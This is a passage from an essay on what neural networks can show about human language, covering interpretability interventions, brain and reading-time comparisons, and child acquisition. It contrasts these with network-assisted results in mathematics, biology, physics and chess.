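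The theorem does not directly undermine Boguraev and colleagues' study, because a single direction is far too simple to store an answer for every sentence. But restricting the search to directions is justified only if the network stores the variable that way, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts differently. Testing on new material is a better safeguard, since Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping failed on names that had not appeared in training. The transfer to a seventh construction is therefore reassuring, but the failures with new vocabulary that Kumon and Yanaka found are worrying.

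### When several explanations pass

Even a reliable test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One such function might be "exactly one of A and B is true", which an algorithm can compute as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

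Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could pass the intervention test for the same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it. Different subsets of a network's components could also reproduce its behavior. Nobody can list every candidate algorithm for a large language model, so a linguist who finds one that fits cannot assume it is the only one.

The filler-gap experiments have a simpler version of this problem, because they test for only one variable, which records whether the sentence has a filler. In some theories of grammar, *who* moves from the object position to the front of the clause. In others, nothing moves, and each phrase between *who* and the gap is marked as missing an object. Both kinds of theory require keeping track of the filler, so the results are compatible with either. To choose between them, researchers would need to find a variable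 that only one theory requires and show that changing it has the predicted effect.

### Clean algorithms or real patterns

In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Millière argues that such interventions will show "in unprecedented detail" which algorithms networks converge on when they solve linguistic tasks, and suggests that the article may undersell this possibility. Futrell and Mahowald share this enthusiasm but expect messier answers. Information in a network is spread over many components, so they doubt that anyone will find a single component that neatly implements a linguist's rule. They add that brains are no tidier, so if knowing grammar required an exact circuit for each rule, people would not know grammar.

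The evidence so far supports Millière on some constructions and Futrell and Mahowald on others. The finding that a few attention heads serve all seven filler-gap constructions is close to the kind of answer Millière hopes for. The varied treatment of *any* and *ever* and the partial blocking of islands fit Futrell and Mahowald's expectations better.

Futrell and Mahowald argue that the tidy rules of linguistic theory need not be fictions, even if the mechanisms are messy. They appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. A pattern is real if it helps to explain and predict what a system does, even if it corresponds to no single mechanism inside. Their example is belief. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to the belief. Attributing the belief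 to them still helps to predict what they will say.

The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are supposed to be in the language or in the head, and whether Futrell and Mahowald have reversed the idea of real patterns. In a standard example, the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and complex shapes emerge and travel across the grid. The underlying level there is simple and the patterns are complex, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe simple patterns on top of a messy underlying level. Futrell and Mahowald reply that not every real pattern is like those in the Game of Life, and that beliefs are a better comparison because what underlies them is complex.

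This answers the objection about simplicity, since Dennett's idea doesn't require the lower level to be simple. It leaves largely open where the patterns are, which matters for the dispute about innate grammar. A rule could be a real pattern in what English speakers say even if no child has an innate mechanism for learning it. Nativists claim that children do have such a mechanism, so they need evidence of it, even if their rules accurately predict what people say.

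## Whether the network's solution tells us about the human one

Even if researchers could state, step by step, how a language model arrives at *are* after "The keys to the cabinet", they would still not know whether people do the same. A how-possibly explanation does not require that knowledge, but treating the network's mechanism as a hypothesis about the mind does.

### Three levels of description

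In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which scientists can describe a system that processes information. At the computational level, they state what the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, they state how it represents the information and what steps it takes. At the implementation level, they describe the physical parts, such as neurons or transistors, that carry out those steps.

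Two systems can compute the same result with different algorithms. The linguist Philip Resnik, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, mentions two ways of computing the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two). An iterative program starts at the beginning and works upward. A recursive program finds the tenth number by finding the ninth and the eighth separately, and finds each of those in the same way. Both programs output 55 for the tenth number, but the iterative one needs 8 additions and the recursive one 54. For the twentieth number, they need 18 and 6,764. The same algorithm can also have different physical implementations, since a laptop or a person with a pencil could run either program.

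Timing two programs can reveal a difference that their outputs don't show. For the same reason, psycholinguists, who study how people process language, measure reading times and brain activity as well as judgments of grammar.

### The invalid inference and the valid one

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers move from such measurements to claims about mechanisms. They find many papers that invite this argument:

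1. If a network does what people do, it will correlate with human behavior or brain activity.
2. This network correlates with human behavior or brain activity.

Conclusion: this network does what people do.

The conclusion does not follow, because a network with a different mechanism might correlate with the human data too. Logicians call the mistake affirming the consequent. Researchers can make the argument valid by reversing premise 1, so that any network that correlates with human data does what people do, but hardly anyone would defend that premise. The valid argument from the original premise is a negative one:

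1. If a network does what people do, it will correlate with human behavior or brain activity.
2. This network does not.

Conclusion: this network does not do what people do.

Guest and Martin complain that researchers accept the positive argument but avoid the negative one. For example, invisible changes to a photo of a panda can make an image-recognition network label it a gibbon. Researchers usually respond by proposing to train or design the network differently. That is a sensible way to look for a better model, but the failure is still evidence against the old one.

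Most scientific evidence makes a hypothesis more probable without deductively proving it. A correlation between a network and people can provide such evidence if networks with other mechanisms would be unlikely to produce it. Some correlations fail this test. For example, Guest and Martin cite a paper in which the activity of neurons in mouse brains correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. A match between a network and people is therefore stronger evidence when fewer mechanisms could have produced it.

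### The contravariance principle

According to the contravariance principle proposed in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021), the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. Many different networks could tell a blank image from a busy one, but far fewer could recognize thousands of objects from any angle. If using language is also a hard task, people and language models may have converged on similar solutions.

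The precedent comes from the study of vision, where researchers trained networks to recognize objects and compared them with recordings from the brains of monkeys and people. They tried to reproduce the responses of each neuron or small brain region with a weighted sum of the network's units. The lower layers best matched V1, an early visual area, and the upper layers best matched the inferotemporal cortex, a late one. Networks that were better at recognizing objects also tended to match the brain better, even though they had not been trained on brain data.

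Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since turned the principle into theorems about pairs of networks. In one theorem, the two networks' states match at two neighboring layers once researchers apply a linear transformation (and a constant shift). Such a match could in principle blend the units together, so that no unit in network A corresponds to any single unit in network B. The theorem rules this out for a hard enough task:

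share of A's units with a counterpart in B ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in A's layer, and m is the smallest number of units that a network of this design needs in that layer to solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80 percent of them have individual counterparts. This is because each unit applies a bend to its input, for instance by turning negative values into zero. A linear transformation cannot remove a bend, so the bends in the two networks have to line up. A second set of theorems shows that if two minimal networks, which have little or no spare capacity, match at the last layer, they also match at every earlier layer.

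Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable". The theorems do not establish this for language. They apply to minimal networks with similar layered designs, and neither a brain nor a large language model is known to be minimal. They also require the two systems to solve the same task, but a language model assigns probabilities to the next word, while a child has to work out what people mean and get them to respond.

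### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Resnik doubts that the principle carries over from vision to language. Recognizing an object is one problem with many competing constraints, whereas language, in Resnik's view, breaks down into very distinct subproblems. A network could then divide the work differently from people. Evolution does not always converge on one solution either. Sharks and dolphins both hunt in the sea, but sharks detect the electric fields of their prey and dolphins use echoes.

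Resnik also imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth after billions of years of separate evolution, read nearly everything ever written within a year, and become excellent conversationalists. If they let scientists examine whatever serves as their brains, Resnik sees no reason to expect the mechanisms inside to correspond to ours. Medical researchers, by comparison, choose model animals for their biological similarity to people rather than their behavior. They study influenza in ferrets, for example, because they already know that ferret lungs work like human ones in the relevant respects.

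Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated the separation between subproblems, and cite evidence that people process grammar, meaning and context together. They would also expect to learn a lot from the aliens. If dolphin scientists had sharks to study, they would have to ask what catching prey requires and whether the dolphin's and shark's mechanisms are alike at some more abstract level.

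That is a good reason to study language models, but anyone who offers it accepts Resnik's main point. The dolphin scientists would learn from the sharks by comparing two mechanisms, and they would have to examine dolphins to do it, because they could not infer echolocation from a shark. The example also suggests that convergence depends on the problem. Sharks and dolphins have very different senses but similar streamlined bodies, because few shapes move quickly through water. Nobody yet knows whether handling grammar also has few workable solutions, or several, as finding prey does.

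### What a how-actually explanation requires

Suzuki and Sugawara take two requirements from a companion to Cao and Yamins's paper on contravariance. A network that meets both would explain how people actually process language, rather than how a system could.

The first requirement is that the network take the same kind of input as people, perform a relevant task, and predict people's behavior broadly, including their mistakes. The second is that its internal states match brain activity under the same kind of transformation that neuroscientists use to map one person's brain activity onto another's. They need a transformation, such as a linear one, because no two brains match neuron for neuron. Holding the network to the same kind prevents researchers from using a mapping so flexible that it would make almost anything match.

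Suzuki and Sugawara accept that object-recognition networks meet both requirements, partly because their errors resemble those of people and other primates. The panda mistaken for a gibbon suggests this is too generous. They judge that language models meet neither requirement yet. The models predict some human behavior poorly, and most train on far more words than a child hears. Neuroscientists also know too little about how the brain processes language to say what a successful match would look like. They can check whether a vision network's layers follow the known order of brain areas, but a 2016 survey found that language specialists did not even agree on where Broca's and Wernicke's areas are.

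The amount of training text is a serious problem for a model of how children learn. It matters less for a model of how adults process sentences, because a network could process them as adults do even if it learned to in an unrealistic way. Evidence about adults should therefore be considered separately.

### Reading times

Surprisal predicts how long people spend on a word, and this is the best-known behavioral resemblance between people and language models. Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips, in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, compare the excitement about this finding to an episode in the 1960s, when psychologists tried to predict a sentence's difficulty from the number of grammatical transformations in its derivation. The theory worked for some constructions and failed for others, and it is now a standard cautionary tale.

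Surprisal also fails to fully account for some reading delays. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take *raced* as the main verb and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach *fell*. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues (2024) collected reading times for sentences with such temporary ambiguities from 2,000 people. Language models also assign low probabilities to words like *fell*, but surprisal predicted a much smaller delay than readers showed. Readers therefore seem to do something at these words, such as revising their analysis of the sentence, that the words' probabilities do not reflect.

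Better language models also do worse at predicting reading times. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023) compared thirteen transformers from two families on two sets of reading data. Within each family, the larger models had lower perplexity but predicted people's reading times less accurately. These models underestimated how long people spend on names, probably because they had memorized many word sequences that ordinary readers would not know.

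This is awkward for the contravariance argument, since in vision the networks that did better at the task resembled the brain more. A defender could answer that large models have gone beyond the human task. People predict words with limited memory and reading experience, and those limits may be among the constraints that force solutions to converge. Futrell and Mahowald propose adding realistic limits to the models' predictions. If a network with such limits also predicted the delay at *fell*, that would greatly strengthen the case for a shared mechanism.

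Even a good fit would not single out one mechanism. Nair and Phillips cite a 2026 model based on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain continually compares its input with its predictions. The model predicted reading times about as well as language models of similar size, although it works differently.

### Brain recordings

The brain evidence at first looked much like the evidence from vision. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. The best transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variance (the variation that is not noise) in some of the recordings. Models that were better at next-word prediction also tended to match brain activity better.

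Untrained transformers also did surprisingly well, which should have raised suspicion. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same data and found that the earlier analysis had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for training. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A simple feature that recorded only closeness in time outperformed the language models.

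When Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighboring sentences together, the untrained models predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position could. These two features, along with word vectors without context, accounted for most of the trained models' success on the main data set. Sentence structure, which is the subject of the dispute about innate grammar, added only a little. In a further commentary, Elliot Murphy and colleagues cite a 2025 brain-imaging study in which models that explicitly represent the relations between words did better than transformers.

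Even a sound correlation between a network's states and brain activity would not show what causes it. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns against concluding that the brain predicts upcoming words just because a network trained to do so predicts brain activity. The network's states also contain information about word meaning, topic and grammar, and any of these could produce the correlation. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* adds that using a network to explain the brain may just replace one black box with another. A simple model with explicit parts can teach researchers more about the brain, even if it predicts brain recordings less accurately.

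### The order in which children and networks learn

Two systems that reach the same end by the same route should pass through similar stages. Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman, also commenting on Futrell and Mahowald, collect evidence that children and language models do not:

| | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest words | mostly names for concrete things; *of* and *the* come late | mostly *the*, periods and commas |
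| Grammar and meaning | meaningful single words before any combinations | correct word sequences before coherent meaning |
| Effect of age or experience | ability to learn a grammar declines around puberty | learning one language speeds up learning a second |

These differences count against the hypothesis that a text-trained network learns language the way a child does. But some follow directly from how the network is trained. A child learns what *ball* means by seeing balls, while a network with only text reduces its errors fastest by learning the most frequent words. The first two rows are therefore weak evidence about whether children and networks acquire grammar differently once they have a vocabulary.

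McDermott-Hinman and Feiman also write that Futrell and Mahowald's argument against the need for language-specific biases requires networks to learn as children do, but the argument from success does not. The two commentators' evidence about new languages is harder to answer. Deaf children without access to a sign language invent gesture systems with more grammatical structure than their families' gestures. In Nicaragua, deaf children at a new school created a sign language, and each later group of pupils added structure to it. The second group, unlike the first, used locations in space to show that two signs referred to the same thing. Learning from input cannot explain structure that the input lacks, so these children must have contributed something themselves. What they contributed may be specific to language, or it may come from how people think and what they need to communicate. Small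 networks that play cooperative games have invented simple codes, but nothing as rich as one deaf child's gestures.

Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt similarly claim that language models "do not afford developmental analysis" of the kind that explains the order in which children acquire English grammar. Children know how verbs combine with nearby subjects and objects at 15 to 16 months, a few months before they link a word like *what* to a distant gap. Lidz and Howitt explain that a child has to know that *devour* needs an object before noticing that one is missing.

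That claim is too strong. Researchers can save copies of a network throughout its training, and Desai and Nair used this method to follow the growth of a filler-gap mechanism. Researchers could also use it to test whether a network learns which verbs need objects before it links fillers to gaps. Lidz and Howitt's contrast between an 18-month-old and a model with "450 million years of input" is also exaggerated. At 30,000 words a day, that would be about 5 quadrillion words, more than 250 times the largest training text mentioned so far. The gap is still enormous on any estimate, and small networks have not closed it.

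### Predictions tested on people

Researchers looked for most of these resemblances after both the network and the human data existed, so they could choose among many networks, layers and measures. That freedom makes a coincidental match more likely. For illustration, if they made 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a coincidental match, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, even if the mechanisms had nothing in common. If they instead predicted one result in advance, the chance of a coincidence would be 5 percent.

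Suppose also that a shared mechanism would produce the named result 80 percent of the time, and would almost certainly produce at least one match among the 20. Someone who was 20 percent confident in a shared mechanism should become about 28 percent confident after the match found by searching, and 80 percent confident after the successful prediction. Philosophers make a related point with the no-miracles argument, which holds that an entirely wrong theory could keep predicting surprising results only by miraculous luck. Cao and Yamins discuss this argument in connection with difficult predictions.

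Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2021) tested such a prediction in *Mechanisms for handling nested dependencies in neural-network language models and humans*. In an LSTM trained on next-word prediction, they found that a very small set of units carried a subject's grammatical number to a distant verb. This mechanism could not handle one long-distance agreement nested inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are heavy", where other words separate *keys* from *are* and also *man* from *holds*. The researchers therefore expected errors on the inner verb, and tested whether people made them when looking for agreement mistakes in such sentences.

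People's errors resembled the network's across many types of sentence. But on the inner verb of the hardest sentences, people still did better than chance, while the network did worse than chance. By the valid form of Guest and Martin's argument, people do not use exactly the network's mechanism. The partial success is also weaker evidence for that mechanism because theories based on limited memory predict trouble with nested sentences too, and an advance prediction favors a network's mechanism only when rival theories predict something else.

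A newer case shows that it also matters which part of a model makes the prediction. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues recorded brain responses to 1,000 sentences and trained a simple model to predict the strength of each response from the internal states of a GPT model. They used the simple model to pick new sentences that it predicted would produce unusually strong or weak responses, and the predictions held in new participants. This is much better evidence that the network's states carry information relevant to the brain's response than a correlation in old data would be. But the researchers had used brain data to fit the link between the two, and a sentence's surprisal and well-formedness were among the main determinants of the response. Many different mechanisms could be sensitive to those properties.

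Boguraev and Mahowald propose that *and* has two meanings, only one of which allows a gap. For a more specific test, researchers could write pairs of sentences with the same verbs, using context to make *and* join either the parts of one event or separate items in a list. They could then use the network's mechanism to predict how acceptable each gap should be, and record those predictions before asking anyone to judge the sentences.

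## How trained networks support claims in other sciences

Researchers in other fields also draw conclusions with the help of networks that nobody fully understands, and some of those conclusions are beyond serious dispute. These cases differ in what supports the claim. In some, a proof checker or an experiment tests what the network proposed. In others, researchers extract a formula from the network and test it, or people study the network's solutions and then perform better themselves.

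### Checking what a network proposes

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released only the 17-million-line version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

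The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that formal statement.
4. Every step of the proof is valid.

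Computers can settle the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept an invalid proof. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

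Only the meaning of the formal statement required human judgment, and mathematicians had dealt with that before this proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib.

The checkers examine only the proof, so shortcuts, memorized passages or unknown biases in Claude would make no difference. People also do not have to understand the proof for it to be checked. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof by machine on November 21, but Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers, dated a day later, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

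A laboratory experiment can do a similar job, though less conclusively. A genomic language model learns to predict each nucleotide in a stretch of DNA (one of the four letters A, C, G and T) from the letters around it. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, used such models to find positions that depend on each other. They replaced the letter at one position with each of the three alternatives and recorded how the odds of each letter changed at another position. The largest change is the dependency between the two positions:

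dependency = max |log (odds after / odds before)|

For example, suppose a substitution raises the probability of T at the other position from 0.1 to 0.9. The odds go from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, and the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4.

These dependencies reveal how RNA molecules fold. RNA is a copy of a stretch of DNA, and its strand folds back on itself where A can pair with T (replaced by U in RNA) and C with G. In one yeast RNA that helps build proteins, T at position 1 pairs with A at position 72. When the researchers changed the T to an A, the model shifted its prediction for position 72 toward T, as the pairing rule requires, although nobody had given it that rule. Across 172 yeast RNAs of this type, the dependencies picked out the known pairs almost perfectly. They also pointed to previously unknown RNA structures, which experiments then confirmed.

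The method resembles the four-way design for fillers and gaps, in which researchers also change one element and measure the effect on the probability of another. But biologists can then test whether two parts of a real molecule are in contact. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues found serious limitations in several of the models they compared. When an experiment can check the prediction, a poor model wastes laboratory time but need not lead to a false conclusion.

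The check is much weaker in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Earlier research had emphasized chemical marks on the DNA, but nine internal features, all of which tracked fragment length, accounted for most of the model's performance. The researchers then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It ranked a random patient above a random healthy person 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

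The 95 percent confidence interval for the fragment-length classifier runs from 56 to 95 percent. A classifier based on the chemical marks scored 55 percent, with an interval from 29 to 79, so the data do not firmly establish that fragment length is the better guide. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The analysis produced a hypothesis that others can test without the model, but the evidence for it is still weak.

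### Extracting a law from a network

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on real astronomical data. The data covered the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals over 30 years. The procedure was:

1. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes the displacement between them and one adjustable number per body, and outputs a force.
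2. The program gives the other body in the pair an equal and opposite force.
3. It adds up the forces on each body and divides by that body's number to get an acceleration.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights and the bodies' numbers until the accelerations match the observed ones.
5. A symbolic regression program searches for a short formula that reproduces the small network's output.

The search tried more than a hundred million formulas made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

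**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two bodies' numbers, which turned out to be their masses, G is a constant, and **r** is the displacement, of length r. The force therefore weakens with the square of the distance. The formula predicted orbits in three further years of data more accurately than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 percent.

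The result depended heavily on built-in assumptions. Step 2 is Newton's third law and step 3 is his second, F = ma. The design also assumes that bodies act on each other in pairs and that the same force rule applies to every pair, wherever it is. Randomly rotating the training data made the network more likely to treat all directions alike, and the formula search favored simple formulas. Because the design already assumed that forces exist, the network only had to learn how force depends on mass and distance. The result therefore supports the inverse-square law within Newton's framework, but not the framework itself. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have succeeded without such assumptions. The approach can also go beyond known laws. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes an earlier version that produced a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a cosmological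 simulation.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) left out the physical assumptions. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token in 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

They then trained the model briefly on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Force is a simple function of mass and distance, so a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers ran symbolic regression on them, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, they gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, and they recovered the correct law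 from its predictions every time.

A broader test supported the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets, each based on a different simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained a copy of the model on each data set and looked at how it extended the function to new cases. The model often gave similar answers for physically very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

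This result is strong evidence that near-perfect prediction does not require generalizing by the underlying law. Kepler showed the same thing in the 17th century when he described orbits as ellipses without any theory of force. The result is weaker evidence about transformers in general, because it comes from one way of presenting the data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed that presentation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the model had to learn which positions are near each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, in a simpler setting with one planet and a fixed sun, and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many recent positions the transformer could use, and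 trained linear probes to decode either the force or the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for shape of ellipse | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

A little arithmetic explains the first row. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

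To predict the next position in an orbit from only the last two, a network must compute something equivalent to the acceleration. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Limiting the input to two positions gives the network no information about gravity, but it rules out this alternative to calculating forces.

It also made the predictions worse, so anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less precisely. One likewise cannot tell from low perplexity which rule a language model follows. Liu and colleagues' probes show that force can be decoded from the network, but not that the network would use it in a new task. The researchers also had to know about force already to look for it.

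### Learning from a network

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could decode many human chess concepts from the program's internal states. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They decoded such concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy from the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent from the deeper ones. These networks may therefore have learned things that correspond to no existing concept, which a probe for existing concepts would miss.

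Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts without specifying them in advance. AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its internal states along the continuation it preferred with those along weaker ones, and searched for a direction **v** that satisfied

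**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at each step, where **z**⁺ is a state on the preferred line and **z**⁻ the matching state on a weaker one. Of the directions that qualified, they took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which makes most of the numbers zero.

This gave them many candidate concepts, so they tested whether each could be taught. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it found the right moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because positions from human games could account for them about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

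Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved the bishop to that square. The pawn's new position later allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead.

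| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

Schut and colleagues give the last grandmaster's gain as 6 points, but the scores imply 9. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error of 0.12 is too small, since those gains and losses imply at least 0.32, but the improvement is still probably more than luck.

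The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may simply have become more willing to consider strange-looking moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. When Schut and colleagues taught the early version of AlphaZero, they ran a control in which it studied randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less. They ran no such control with the grandmasters. The grandmasters' scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, since a correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. That standard is reasonable in chess only because AlphaZero's results against other players show independently that its moves are good.

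### What linguistics lacks

The cases differ in what the network supplied and what now supports the claim:

| Claim | The network supplied | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | a proof | proof checkers |
| Certain RNAs fold in a certain way | likely contacts | laboratory experiments |
| Gravity weakens with the square of distance | a force function | the extracted formula's fit to new data |
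| People can learn certain new chess ideas | example solutions | grandmasters' results on new puzzles |
| Learners do not need innate bias B to acquire grammar G | an example of a learner | the network itself, if it lacks B and has acquired G |

A linguist who argues from a network's success needs the network itself as evidence, because it is the counterexample, whereas mathematicians, biologists and physicists could delete their networks and still have their evidence. Mathematicians also use counterexamples, but a computer can usually confirm that these have the required properties. No procedure can certify that a network lacks B or has acquired all of G.

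Lemos and colleagues trained their network on orbits to learn about orbits, so they could test the result against more orbits. Language models are trained on sentences, but the dispute in linguistics is also about a different learner, the child. Even a complete account of how a model works would leave what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, which here is uncertainty about whether children learn in the same way. Such an account is also hard to establish, because the results of interventions on a model often fit more than one.

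Some questions in linguistics are closer to the biological case. For example, linguists can use a network to find a possible pattern in which sentences English speakers accept, then check it with speakers. Boguraev and Mahowald's proposal about the two meanings of *and* can be tested this way. A law extracted from a language model would also be about sentences, so linguists could test it on speakers without showing that the model learns as children do. The dispute about innate grammar has no equally direct test, since nobody can raise a child who lacks a supposed innate bias.

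### What linguistics could borrow

Linguists could agree on exactly what they are claiming before they have the result. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was public before the proof, so nobody could adjust it to fit. In the dispute about islands, by contrast, Wilcox and colleagues and Lan and colleagues disagree about how much a network must learn to count as having acquired the grammar. The two teams could agree on the constructions, the training text and the passing score before anyone trains a network. Separate teams could then write their own test sentences, because the same error is unlikely to appear in every set. Mathematicians ran several checkers for the same reason.

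A comparison learner like Vafa and colleagues' would be just as useful in linguistics. Theirs showed that a learner with the right information could solve the force task. Yedetore and colleagues had no equivalent when their networks failed to learn the question rule from speech to children. If a learner with a built-in preference for hierarchical rules succeeded on the same text, the networks' failure would be better evidence that such a preference matters. If that learner also failed, the problem might be the text or the test.

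The physics studies also show the value of stating assumptions and changing them one at a time. Lemos and colleagues could list the assumptions they had built in, and Liu and colleagues showed that one modest restriction led a network to compute forces instead of fitting ellipses. Linguists have begun to do this by adding a stack to a network or choosing its starting weights. They could also search for the weakest addition that lets a network learn a disputed construction it otherwise fails to learn, using a realistic amount of speech. If that addition also helped with music or arithmetic, it would count against the nativist claim that the necessary bias is specific to language. If no general-purpose addition worked after a thorough search, the nativist claim would gain support, although no search can cover every possible addition.

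The chess study suggests a way to test whether a network has learned a pattern that linguists have missed. Linguists could study sentences that the network treats alike, with no label or explanation, and then predict how acceptable speakers will find new ones. A second group would study randomly chosen sentences, a control the chess study lacked. Both groups' predictions should be scored against speakers' judgments, whereas the chess study used the network's answers as the correct ones.
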